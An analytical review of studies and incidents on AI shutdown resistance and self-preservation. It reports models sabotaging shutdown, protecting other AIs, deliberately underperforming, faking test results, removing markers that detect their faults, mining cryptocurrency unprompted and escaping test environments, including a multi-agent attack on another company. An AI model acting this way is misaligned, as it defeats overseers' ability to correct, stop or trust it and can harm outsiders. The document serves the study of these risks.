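*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. A model had to solve maths problems on a simulated computer, using a command to request each one. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would run a program that shut the model down. The model could make the request anyway, or interfere with the program and keep working. The researchers counted it as resisting if it went on to answer later problems.

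Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. He doesn't find this surprising, because the models had instructions to finish the task and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He is more surprised by what happened when the user's message told them to allow shutdown. GPT-5 then never resisted and o3 resisted in only 2 percent of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 percent. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task lowered the figure only to 67 percent. It fell to 2 percent when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

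Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. You might expect the opposite, since developers use the system prompt for standing instructions. The highest rate of resistance despite an explicit instruction not to interfere was 97 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 96 to 98 percent. The narrow interval means that chance had very little effect on that figure, but it applies only to one model doing this task with this prompt, and doesn't show what the model would do in another situation.

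### Was it disobedience or confusion?

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar test to find out why models resist shutdown. They ran each version 1,000 times with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Instructions to Gemini | Accepted shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
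| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Solve the problems (the shutdown message comes only after it has finished) | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, so the first figure doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 percent of runs. It often just tried to hand in its answers early. In the second version, whenever Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning included a need to finish the task or save its progress. Sometimes it did nothing because it thought that was how to accept shutdown, which is why the third version includes instructions for complying.

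The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. These results don't rule out occasional resistance. A model that resisted 0.3 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of not resisting in 1,000 runs, yet would resist about 3,000 times in a million shutdowns. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a few failures might appear in a larger sample, and they don't claim that their instructions would work everywhere.

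Palisade Research, which ran the original experiment, had also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own test and found that it worked less well than theirs. They conclude that models are sensitive to wording, perhaps too sensitive, and that this could cause harm that neither the user nor the model intended. But they don't think the maths test is much evidence that models value their own survival.

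A critic in the comments worries that a model can work out that avoiding shutdown would help it finish a task, because the same reasoning could lead it to do other things that people don't want. A clear instruction may override this reasoning in one case, but nobody can write an instruction for every case. The critic also expects the reasoning to have more influence as developers train models on longer tasks. One of the researchers answers that the results can be explained by a model resisting because a particular task requires it to stay on, and that they aren't evidence that training has given the model a general tendency to preserve itself.

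Both points seem right. Gemini's compliance after finishing its work, shown in the last row of the table, counts against a survival instinct. But the instrumental argument also predicts it, since Russell's coffee robot would have no reason to resist once it had delivered the coffee. The third row suggests that an unfinished task gives today's models only a weak reason to resist, since one clear paragraph is enough to outweigh it. This resembles the theorem-proving AI that obeyed its operators' ban because breaking it would have lowered the value of a proof.

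Clearer wording had a similar effect in a test of whether models hide their abilities. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya gave the model DeepSeek R1 a document about its own evaluation. The document said that if R1 got more than half of some arithmetic questions right, its developers would not deploy it and would make it unlearn things. R1 could answer nearly all of the questions, but it scored 50 percent or less in about 60 percent of runs.

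R1 may have scored low because it thought the researchers wanted it to, although this looks like self-protection. In its reasoning, R1 often quoted a sentence saying that the researchers wanted to find out whether they could deploy it, and concluded that they were asking for a low score. When Gerson and Aditya removed the sentence and revised the document, R1 scored that low, deliberately or accidentally, in only 6.5 percent of runs with one version and 4.2 percent with another, which is close to its rate when it has a reason to do well. For o3, the rate fell from 31.6 percent to zero.

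Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about what the user wanted explained all the underperformance. The evidence is less clear, because their revisions also made the threat less prominent. One revision put the threat under a heading that told models to ignore it, and the other moved it to a list of past changes at the bottom of the document. R1 may have understood the user better, or the threat may have influenced it less. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also advised this project, so it isn't fully independent support for their explanation.

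### How much can we learn from one task?

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much from the maths test about whether an AI would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. The models were doing nothing harmful, so a request to stop gave them no warning of a disaster. The experiment also used only one task. He adds that most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which others already considered unusually unsafe, and that the results for the other twelve models might even count against widespread resistance. He also cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda's finding that models comply when the request and the reasons for it are clear.

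His point about Grok 4 is persuasive if you only count resistance after a clear instruction in the user's message. It is less persuasive without that instruction, since o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 did. People won't always remember to include the instruction, and they may put it in the system prompt, where it works less well.

A newer test also suggests that the behaviour isn't limited to a few American models. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of runs when it received only a warning. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita adds that the model was working through a series of maths problems at the time, and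 that the figure was 2.56 percent when the model was clearly instructed to allow shutdown.

So the main results hold up with another developer's model and another group of testers, but on nearly the same task. Fangcun found that the model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 models at obeying explicit instructions to allow shutdown, and in tests of blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But in one long task it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with it. This is a small case of an AI taking computing resources to finish its work. Fangcun's researchers wrote that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution".

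In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of behaviour that could lead to people losing control of AI. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, covered the whole of that ability or tendency, and had results that would apply outside the laboratory. No study got a high rating on this last point. The reviewers judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that there is some evidence for it, but with serious limitations.

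This rating describes the evidence and doesn't mean that self-preservation is unlikely. Uuk and colleagues covered models only up to mid-2025, so we can't tell from their review what newer ones would do. They also point out that researchers may never be able to run realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviour responsibly. On the other hand, they chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than failures to find anything, so their sample probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

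### Blackmail and loyalty between models

Anthropic used fictional emails in the blackmail test that Russell and Boudry interpreted differently, and later tested 16 models in similar situations. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reports that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked sensitive information, even when explicitly told not to. Anthropic said it hadn't seen anything similar in actual use of Claude.

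A prompt can make this kind of behaviour much more likely. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes research published by Google DeepMind in March, which found that earlier cases of blackmail and covert resistance had depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the original goal. Without that emphasis, the risk fell to almost nothing, and businesses almost never write prompts like that. The argument predicts some of this, because an AI that cares more about a goal has more reason to resist anyone who interrupts it. But because the prompt matters so much, we can't use the blackmail test to estimate how often a model would do this in an ordinary office.

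Two other experiments from 2026 are harder to explain this way, because the models had little to gain. Dawn Song and her colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz asked seven models to evaluate another AI or manage its files. If a model did its job properly, the other AI would be shut down. Nobody asked the models to prevent this, and Song says the prompts didn't stress the importance of the task.

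All seven models protected the other AI at significant rates. Some raised its scores, disabled its shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of runs when it had a history of working well with the other AI. Some models cheated on the grading only when they thought nobody was watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused instead, arguing that the other AI deserved a chance to appeal.

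The presence of another AI also affected whether a model resisted its own shutdown. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 1 percent of runs when it was alone and 31 percent when it had information about another AI. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were shut down, the other AI would "lose its partner". The same model can therefore look almost entirely safe or quite unsafe, depending on a detail of the situation unrelated to its ability.

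Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford tested 17 models as agents. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the agents sabotaged another agent's shutdown in 38.3 percent of runs, compared with 8.4 percent in control runs. The researchers deliberately gave the agents no task to finish before the shutdown and asked them only to explore their surroundings.

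Sabotage was more common when there were more agents or shutdown seemed more final, and less common when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger or the setting made shutdown seem routine. Forbidding sabotage reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Giving the agents an unrelated task stopped it almost completely, but the rate rose again if the task itself triggered the shutdown.

This is nearly the opposite of the maths test, where models resisted because they had work to finish. An agent with no task has no instrumental reason to save a partner, but one that imitates people might do so out of loyalty, especially if the shutdown resembles a death. It might think about this less when it has a task. The results therefore fit Omohundro's argument less well than Russell's idea that models pick up human drives from their training data.

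Besides imitation, Song's team suggests that models may have learned from safety training to avoid harm and may be applying that lesson too broadly, or that they may have a genuine preference for preserving AIs. Song says she doesn't know which explanation is right. Kahn points out that Anthropic says in Claude's constitution that it will try to preserve the weights of retired models, which might have given Claude the idea that deletion is bad. Whatever the reason, a company that uses one AI to supervise another can't assume that the supervising AI will report failures honestly.

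### Do the most capable models resist the most?

The AI researcher Ethan Perez and his colleagues published a study in 2023 in which they gave language models questionnaires. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that larger models in the study expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals. It also reports that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown if they had more reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers determine its reward. However, a model that says it wants to stay on may not act to avoid being shut down.

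Schlatter's results seem to support a link with capability, since the three most capable models resisted in around nine runs out of ten. But two of the three came from OpenAI and may share whatever in their training caused this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another leading model of the time, resisted less often. A model also needs some skill to resist in the maths test, because it must notice that it can interfere with the program and then manage to do it. Roughly:

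P(resists) = P(finds a way) × P(uses it)

Suppose a weak model finds a way to interfere with shutdown in 20 percent of runs and uses it in 90 percent of those, while a stronger model finds a way in 95 percent of runs but uses it in only 40 percent of those. The stronger model resists more often overall, in 38 percent of runs compared with 18 percent, even though it is much less likely to resist when it can. The higher rate would still matter to anyone trying to switch the stronger model off, but it wouldn't show that greater capability makes a model more inclined to resist shutdown.

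*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) used a test that needs no technical skill. A company has to decide whether to replace one AI system with another that scores slightly better. Each model gives advice twice with the same scores, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. The model has favoured itself both times if it argues as the current system that the improvement is too small to justify switching, but argues as the replacement that the company should switch. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which this happens.

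A model that answered at random would favour itself both times in a quarter of the scenarios, so the baseline for this rate is 25%. But it would also argue against itself both times in another quarter, and the researchers found that this was extremely rare. They also asked models to judge the same scenarios as outsiders. Models usually gave the same advice as the replacement that they gave as outsiders, but often gave different advice as the current system. This suggests that most of the bias came from models defending their place as the current system, though they may just have been playing the part that the prompt gave them.

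Thirteen of the 23 models had a rate above 40 percent. Migliarini and colleagues compared the rates with scores on GPQA, a test of difficult graduate-level questions, and concluded that the bias didn't depend on general ability. The correlation is about −0.2, so models with higher scores tended to have slightly lower rates, but it becomes about +0.1 without the two weakest models. A model's GPQA score is therefore almost no use for predicting how often it will favour itself.

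The differences between developers are much larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a fast version of Grok 4 all scored between 83 and 86 percent on GPQA, but their self-preservation rates were 3.5, 20.3, 39.9 and 77.7 percent. Comparing models from the same developer doesn't reveal a consistent trend either:

| Models compared | GPQA score | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 3.3 70B | 25.9% → 49.8% | 66.2% → 28.5% |
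| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite → Flash | 47.4% → 68.3% | 42.1% → 26.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b → gpt-oss-120b | 68.8% → 78.2% | 54.8% → 51.5% |
| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | 85.6% → 90.3% | 20.3% → 61.3% |

In the first three pairs, the more capable model favours itself less often. In the last pair, the more capable model favours itself three times as often, although its GPQA score is less than five points higher. A difference that large probably comes from how OpenAI trained the two models.

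A low rate of resistance doesn't always mean good judgement. In a version with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to its own replacement at least half the time with every rival offered, including some that scored lower than it did. Migliarini and colleagues suspect that its safety training went too far. For people who want to keep control of an AI, yielding too readily is a much better fault than resisting, but it is still a weakness if another system can persuade the AI to step aside just by asking.

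Training can also change this behaviour without making a model noticeably more or less capable. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training a model on short examples of an AI explaining why its continued operation matters. Researchers then talked to the model about shutdown and replacement for up to eight turns, and a separate AI scored how strongly it argued for its own survival. The model scored 8 out of 10 in one conversation, in which it was playing a university help-desk assistant, though it didn't refuse to cooperate or deceive anyone. Cullen and colleagues had made two other models less likely to give something up to influence their own shutdown.

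In Migliarini's test, models favoured themselves less often when they reasoned more. The small model Qwen3-8B favoured itself in 85.6 percent of scenarios without reasoning and 41.6 percent with it. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 69.8 percent at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9 percent at the highest. Perhaps reasoning helps a model compare the scores regardless of which system it is supposed to be.

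Reasoning may also help a model notice that it is being tested. When the researchers told a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was in an evaluation, its rate fell from 33.2 to 19.7 percent, while the ordinary version's rate stayed at around 77 percent. Fangcun similarly warns that DeepSeek's model often seemed to recognise its tests, so it might behave differently in normal use.

Recognising a test can also make a model seem more resistant to shutdown. In Google DeepMind's maths test, Gemini's reasoning sometimes treated the shutdown message as part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve. This happened in a third of the runs where it had no advance warning and failed to comply, and in 89 percent of the smaller number where it was warned and still failed. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, a change in their resistance could come from a change in their goals or in how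 they interpret what the researchers want, and we can't tell which from the rates alone.

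## What have self-modifying and autonomous AI systems done in practice?

In the shutdown tests, researchers threatened a model and recorded its reaction. Researchers have also let AI systems change themselves, and developers have caught models overstepping limits during ordinary training and office work. Some of these systems clearly did things nobody had asked for. It is harder to tell whether any of them sought more capability for itself, or whether they were all just trying to finish a task.

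### Agents that become less cautious as they learn

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies language-model agents that improve themselves as they work. Such an agent can retrain its weights, store lessons in memory, write or download tools, or change its workflow (the series of steps it follows). The researchers call these changes "misevolution" when they have bad results that nobody intended.

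Researchers tested models that had learned by setting and solving their own coding problems. They gave the models lists of harmful requests before and after this training, and used another model to judge whether each response was safe. Every model gave fewer safe responses afterwards, even though the practice problems contained nothing openly harmful. When the researchers repeated the training and checked every ten steps, they found that safety declined gradually over 200 steps. A different agent learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before this training, but not afterwards.

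For memory and workflow, they used 160 requests for malicious code:

| | Before | After the agent changed | With an added safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New memories: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| New memories: attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow: attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

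The agent in the first two rows had spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and summarising what worked. The agent in the last two rows had adopted a workflow of writing three answers and then combining them into one. This looked innocuous, but the combining step favoured the most detailed answer, which is likely to be the most dangerous one if someone has asked for malware.

The added instruction told the first agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and the second to pay attention to safety when combining answers. The instruction recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals. Even a short course of safety training failed to fully restore the safety of one of the self-trained models. It raised the model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below the level before self-training.

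An agent with memory can also learn the wrong lesson about what people want. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent behaved well for the first 50 or so. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began offering refunds to people who hadn't asked for one. In another example, a medical agent reassured someone who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Across 40 cases like these, seven leading models took a harmful shortcut 72 percent of the time on average, and never did so without the memories. The researchers wrote those memories by hand to make the shortcut tempting, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in normal use.

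They also found that agents often built insecure tools, or used sound ones carelessly, and almost never noticed malicious code hidden in programs they downloaded. These tests had no earlier measurement for comparison, so they show that the agents were careless but not that they had become more so. As in the shutdown tests, a clear instruction helped a great deal. One model rejected 7 percent of the malicious programs by default and 69 percent when told to refuse anything unsafe.

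Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, looked at memory alone. They left the weights of seven models unchanged and let them collect memories from harmless tasks, such as using websites or doing chores in a simulated house. Then they gave the models harmful tasks. The figures below, for four of the models, are attack success rates, roughly the percentage of harmful tasks that the agent went along with:

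| | Browser tasks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The other three models also got worse. To test whether longer prompts alone caused this, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on the browser tasks was then 38 percent, almost the same as before it had any memories. Using more memories at once made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

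No model returned to its original level. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B's rate on another test rose only slightly, from about 52 percent to just over 55 percent during more than 800 steps. In the shorter runs, most of the damage occurred early and then levelled off.

Zhao and colleagues think the problem is that these memories only cover how to complete tasks. Remembering how to light a stove safely, for example, doesn't teach an agent when not to light it. Adding memories of refusing harmful tasks made the agents safer, but they also failed at more harmless tasks.

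Part of the apparent loss of caution was a gain in competence. The researchers had people examine cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18 to 39 percent of the household cases, depending on the model, the memories had mainly helped the agent write a properly formatted plan, which it had previously failed to do. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, may look safest in the household column because it was bad at all chores, including dangerous ones.

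In both studies, the agents became more willing to do what someone asked, including things their developers had trained them to refuse. Neither study shows an agent trying to escape control. An agent that writes malware on request is, if anything, too obedient, and might well shut down on request too. The results are still a warning, because an agent's willingness to accept shutdown or stay within its task may also depend on training that later experience can weaken, though neither study tested this.

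The agents also showed none of the caution that Salib expects of an AI deciding whether to change itself, but they never faced that decision because their designers had built the learning into them.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

In an early experiment with language models, the *Self-Taught Optimizer* (2023), Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues wrote a short program that prompts a language model for several improvements to a piece of code and keeps the best. They then used the program to improve its own code. With GPT-4, later versions became better at improving other code, but with weaker models they became worse. Only the program changed, since the language model's weights stayed fixed.

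GPT-4 turned off a safeguard meant to contain the code in fewer than one in 200 of its proposals, in one case supposedly for efficiency. A warning in the prompt didn't reduce this. In another case, the program exploited a flaw in the scoring and was scored at more than 1,000 percent accuracy.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is named after Schmidhuber's theoretical program, but drops the requirement to prove that a change will help and instead tests each change after making it. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has it modify its own code, and adds the new version to the archive if it still works. Over many rounds, the best agent's score on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. The underlying language model again stayed the same.

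Some of the system's agents claimed to have run tests they had never run, and produced false records of the results. The researchers asked the system to fix this, and scored it using markers in the records that revealed when an agent had made something up. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers found out because they could trace every change through the archive.

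Both systems improved themselves because people told them to, so their behavior isn't evidence of whether an AI would seek improvement unprompted. They broke limits that kept them from scoring higher, and there is no sign that they sought a higher score as a means to anything else. But the second case is still worrying, because the system improved its rating by disabling the means of detecting its faults.

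### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The ROME agent is a more promising candidate for an AI that sought resources. A team at Alibaba trained it by reinforcement learning to write software and carry out other long tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that early one morning the company's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. The team suspected an intruder or a configuration error, but the alerts kept returning, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was running code.

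The logs showed that the agent had started the activity itself. In one case it had connected to an outside computer in a way that can get around a network's defences. It had also used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations that earn digital money. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its tasks didn't require them.

The ROME team describes the mining as "instrumental side effects" of using tools during training, and doesn't claim that ROME was mining for its own purposes. The phrase is odd because something instrumental serves a goal, while a side effect needn't serve any. The team doesn't explain what the agent would have done with the money or who would have received it.

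Mining is also a strange choice for an AI that wants computing power, because it uses computing power up. An agent following Omohundro's argument might mine to buy something more useful, but then we would expect some sign of a plan to spend the money. A more mundane explanation is that agents try many things during training, and that ROME's training data included many accounts of servers on which somebody had secretly installed mining software, though this is only a guess. ROME's behaviour still shows that a system can take computing resources without permission when its task doesn't require them, which the code-rewriting programs did not show.

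The team later trained the agent on examples of tasks with hidden security risks, to teach it to choose the safe course.

In October 2026, CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reported that the Canadian company Cohere had asked another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead examined the machine it was running on and tried to send a test file to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing, although its written reasoning had indicated that it wouldn't. Cohere's test environment blocked the attempt.

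This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but Cohere points out that there could still be up to 100 attempts a week on a service that handles 10 million actions in that time. Cohere sells AI models that compete with Alibaba's. It conceded that it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate.

Outside researchers quoted in The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* think the model's attempt to send a file to Alibaba's servers was probably left over from training. If Alibaba's practice tasks routinely stored files on its own servers, the model would have learned to put files there. The researchers also objected that Cohere's test gave the model the start of a network command and let it fill in the address, which steers it towards that behaviour. The file contained only placeholder text, and the model would have gained nothing by sending it.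 Their explanation seems right, and something similar could be true of ROME.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the most serious incident so far, OpenAI's agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers.

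METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack and the rest did not, so access to the board was not enough to make every agent take part.

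METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and that finding the answers was less important to them.

This is much like the earlier example of an AI whose operators have told it not to open a file. Knowing how a test is scored would help almost any agent that wanted a high score on any test. The agents sought that knowledge and ignored the limits in their way. They also became more capable by gaining one another's help and access to another company's systems. As far as METR could tell, though, they wanted all this to do well on the test. Nothing in its main finding suggests that they were trying to grow or to stay switched on after the test.

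Some caution is necessary, because a model's written reasoning isn't a perfect guide to why it acts. Qwen, for example, did something different from what its reasoning had indicated. METR, however, had many messages between agents, which are better evidence than one model's account of itself.

People had also made the attack easier. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees had told executives months before the attack that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

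The article counts a dozen or so incidents in which OpenAI's systems, without instructions, tried to break into organisations (including US government websites), hid their mistakes, made up data, or tried to contact other chatbots. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said this was in some sense "an OpenAI-specific problem" and blamed bad security and "sloppy model training practices". He may be right about the number of incidents, but Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models got out of test environments and attacked other systems, so better management at one company wouldn't solve the problem.

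### Finishing the task at any price

At least one OpenAI model was willing to destroy itself over a small job, which an AI that breaks rules in order to survive and grow shouldn't be. Heute's *OpenAI-KI zerstört eigene Testumgebung* describes a model that was supposed to rate some chats but didn't have the files. It invented seven conversations and rated those. When this didn't work, it briefly considered admitting failure, but then decided to wreck its own test environment because the missing files might appear after a restart.

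The model noted in its reasoning that it might no longer work afterwards, but went ahead anyway. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the run for human review. This behaviour is the opposite of self-preservation, but it should not reassure anyone trying to control the model, because an AI that will sacrifice itself to finish a task may just as readily sacrifice something that belongs to other people.

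In July, OpenAI suspended its staff's limited access to an experimental model designed for long tasks, which had recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. According to Inc. Russia, the model had got around the restrictions on its environment and submitted code to a public website, despite instructions to post its results only in the company's internal chat. OpenAI restored access after adding monitoring and training the model to retain its instructions for longer.

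Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, sees this as an early form of instrumental convergence. The model worked around its restrictions to complete the assigned task, even though the user obviously wouldn't have wanted it to. He credits OpenAI for taking the model offline and publishing a candid account. But he doesn't think monitoring is a lasting solution for a model that keeps trying to escape, since the model will also get better at escaping.

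His description fits most of these incidents, since breaking out of an environment is useful for many tasks. But breaking out is a much more limited goal than the ones on Bostrom's list. The model acted to get past one obstacle and complete one task, and there is no sign that it tried to keep the access for later.

OpenAI had similar trouble with a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the public release planned for October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model can exceed its scope by trying too hard to be helpful, so the decision is better evidence of how well OpenAI could control the model than of the model's goals. It also shows that a developer will sometimes give up a release for this reason, though a summer of bad publicity may also have influenced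 OpenAI.

### A model that read about its own shutdown

In early October 2026, OpenAI described a case that resembles the theory more closely. One of its models, working as a researcher's assistant, learned from a conversation in the office chat that an update might shut down its running copy.

Inc. Russia gives the fullest account. In its reasoning, the model judged the situation critical and wrote that it needed to preserve continuity. It considered setting up a job outside its own environment to alert someone or restart it. It also considered whether to message the researcher at once or wait until morning, taking into account that the researcher wanted an agent that was always running.

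It then dropped the idea of the outside job. It saved notes for a handover, sent the researcher a private message about the coming interruption, and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it updated its settings and moved itself to the new environment.

ITHome's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI 内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* reports that an internal OpenAI model considered restarting itself after learning it would be shut down. The OpenAI safety researcher Marcus Williams, quoted in the article, doesn't think this counts as misalignment yet, but says a model that thinks about and prepares for its shutdown could make other incidents more serious. Both points seem fair. A conscientious human assistant would also leave notes and warn the boss before an interruption, and the model's stated reason for staying on was partly that the researcher wanted it to.

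The case would have been more informative if the researcher had refused to provide the key. Because the model could get the key by asking, secretly arranging its own restart would have gained it little and might have got it into trouble. A model that respected people's decisions would have asked openly, but so would one that aimed only to keep running and recognised that asking was safer. The incident does show that a model can notice a threat to its continued operation and think of a way around it while at work, not only in a shutdown test.

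OpenAI disclosed two other incidents at the same time. During an evaluation, a research model exploited security weaknesses and gained access to an internal server for designing chips. Another model copied source code out of a protected environment during training. Neither account gives evidence that the first model accessed the server to get better hardware, though an AI seeking better hardware might well be interested in chip designs. All three descriptions come from OpenAI, and Inc. Russia notes that nobody has independently checked them.

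### Could faults build up across generations?

In every case so far, people could retrain, restrict or withdraw the system. Anthropic has warned that misalignment could compound as models do more of the work of building their successors. A model with a slight fault might pass it on through the training data it writes, the code it changes or the tests it designs. The next model could then add a fault of its own.

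Whether faults build up over generations depends on what share of them people catch, and a modest difference in that share can change the outcome. If each generation makes faults 20 percent more common and developers then remove 10 percent of them, the number of faults changes by a factor of 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 each time and doubles in nine generations. If developers remove 20 percent instead, the factor is 0.96, and the number of faults falls by about 30 percent over nine generations.

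Nobody has measured these rates for real generations of models. The closest evidence comes from studies of self-improving agents, and their results differ. Shao and colleagues found that a model that kept training itself gradually became less safe, and that simple repairs recovered only part of the loss. This is what you would expect if faults compound. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, most of the damage came early and the rate then stayed roughly level, which looks more like a single loss than a compounding one.

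There is better evidence that one model can pass a trait to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favour owls, had it generate sequences of numbers that contained nothing about owls, and trained a second model on them. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. The researchers also passed on misaligned behaviour this way, even after filtering out numbers with unpleasant associations.

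The effect depended on the two models having the same or nearly the same starting point, and it largely disappeared when they came from different families. A company that builds its next model on a new base model may avoid this problem, but not more ordinary ones, such as a model writing bad training examples or leaving a weakness in the code.

Whether the checks stay reliable matters just as much. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed the markers would have looked like an improvement to anyone who saw only its score. Models in Song's experiments raised the scores of other AIs to save them from shutdown. If developers use current models to test their successors, they could catch fewer faults while each generation adds more, and both changes raise the number in the calculation above.

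Successive models from the same developer have improved on some tests of accepting shutdown or replacement and worsened on others, which doesn't look like a tendency that compounds steadily from one model to the next. But models have done a large share of the work on their successors for only a few months, so there has been little time to see which tendencies they pass on.
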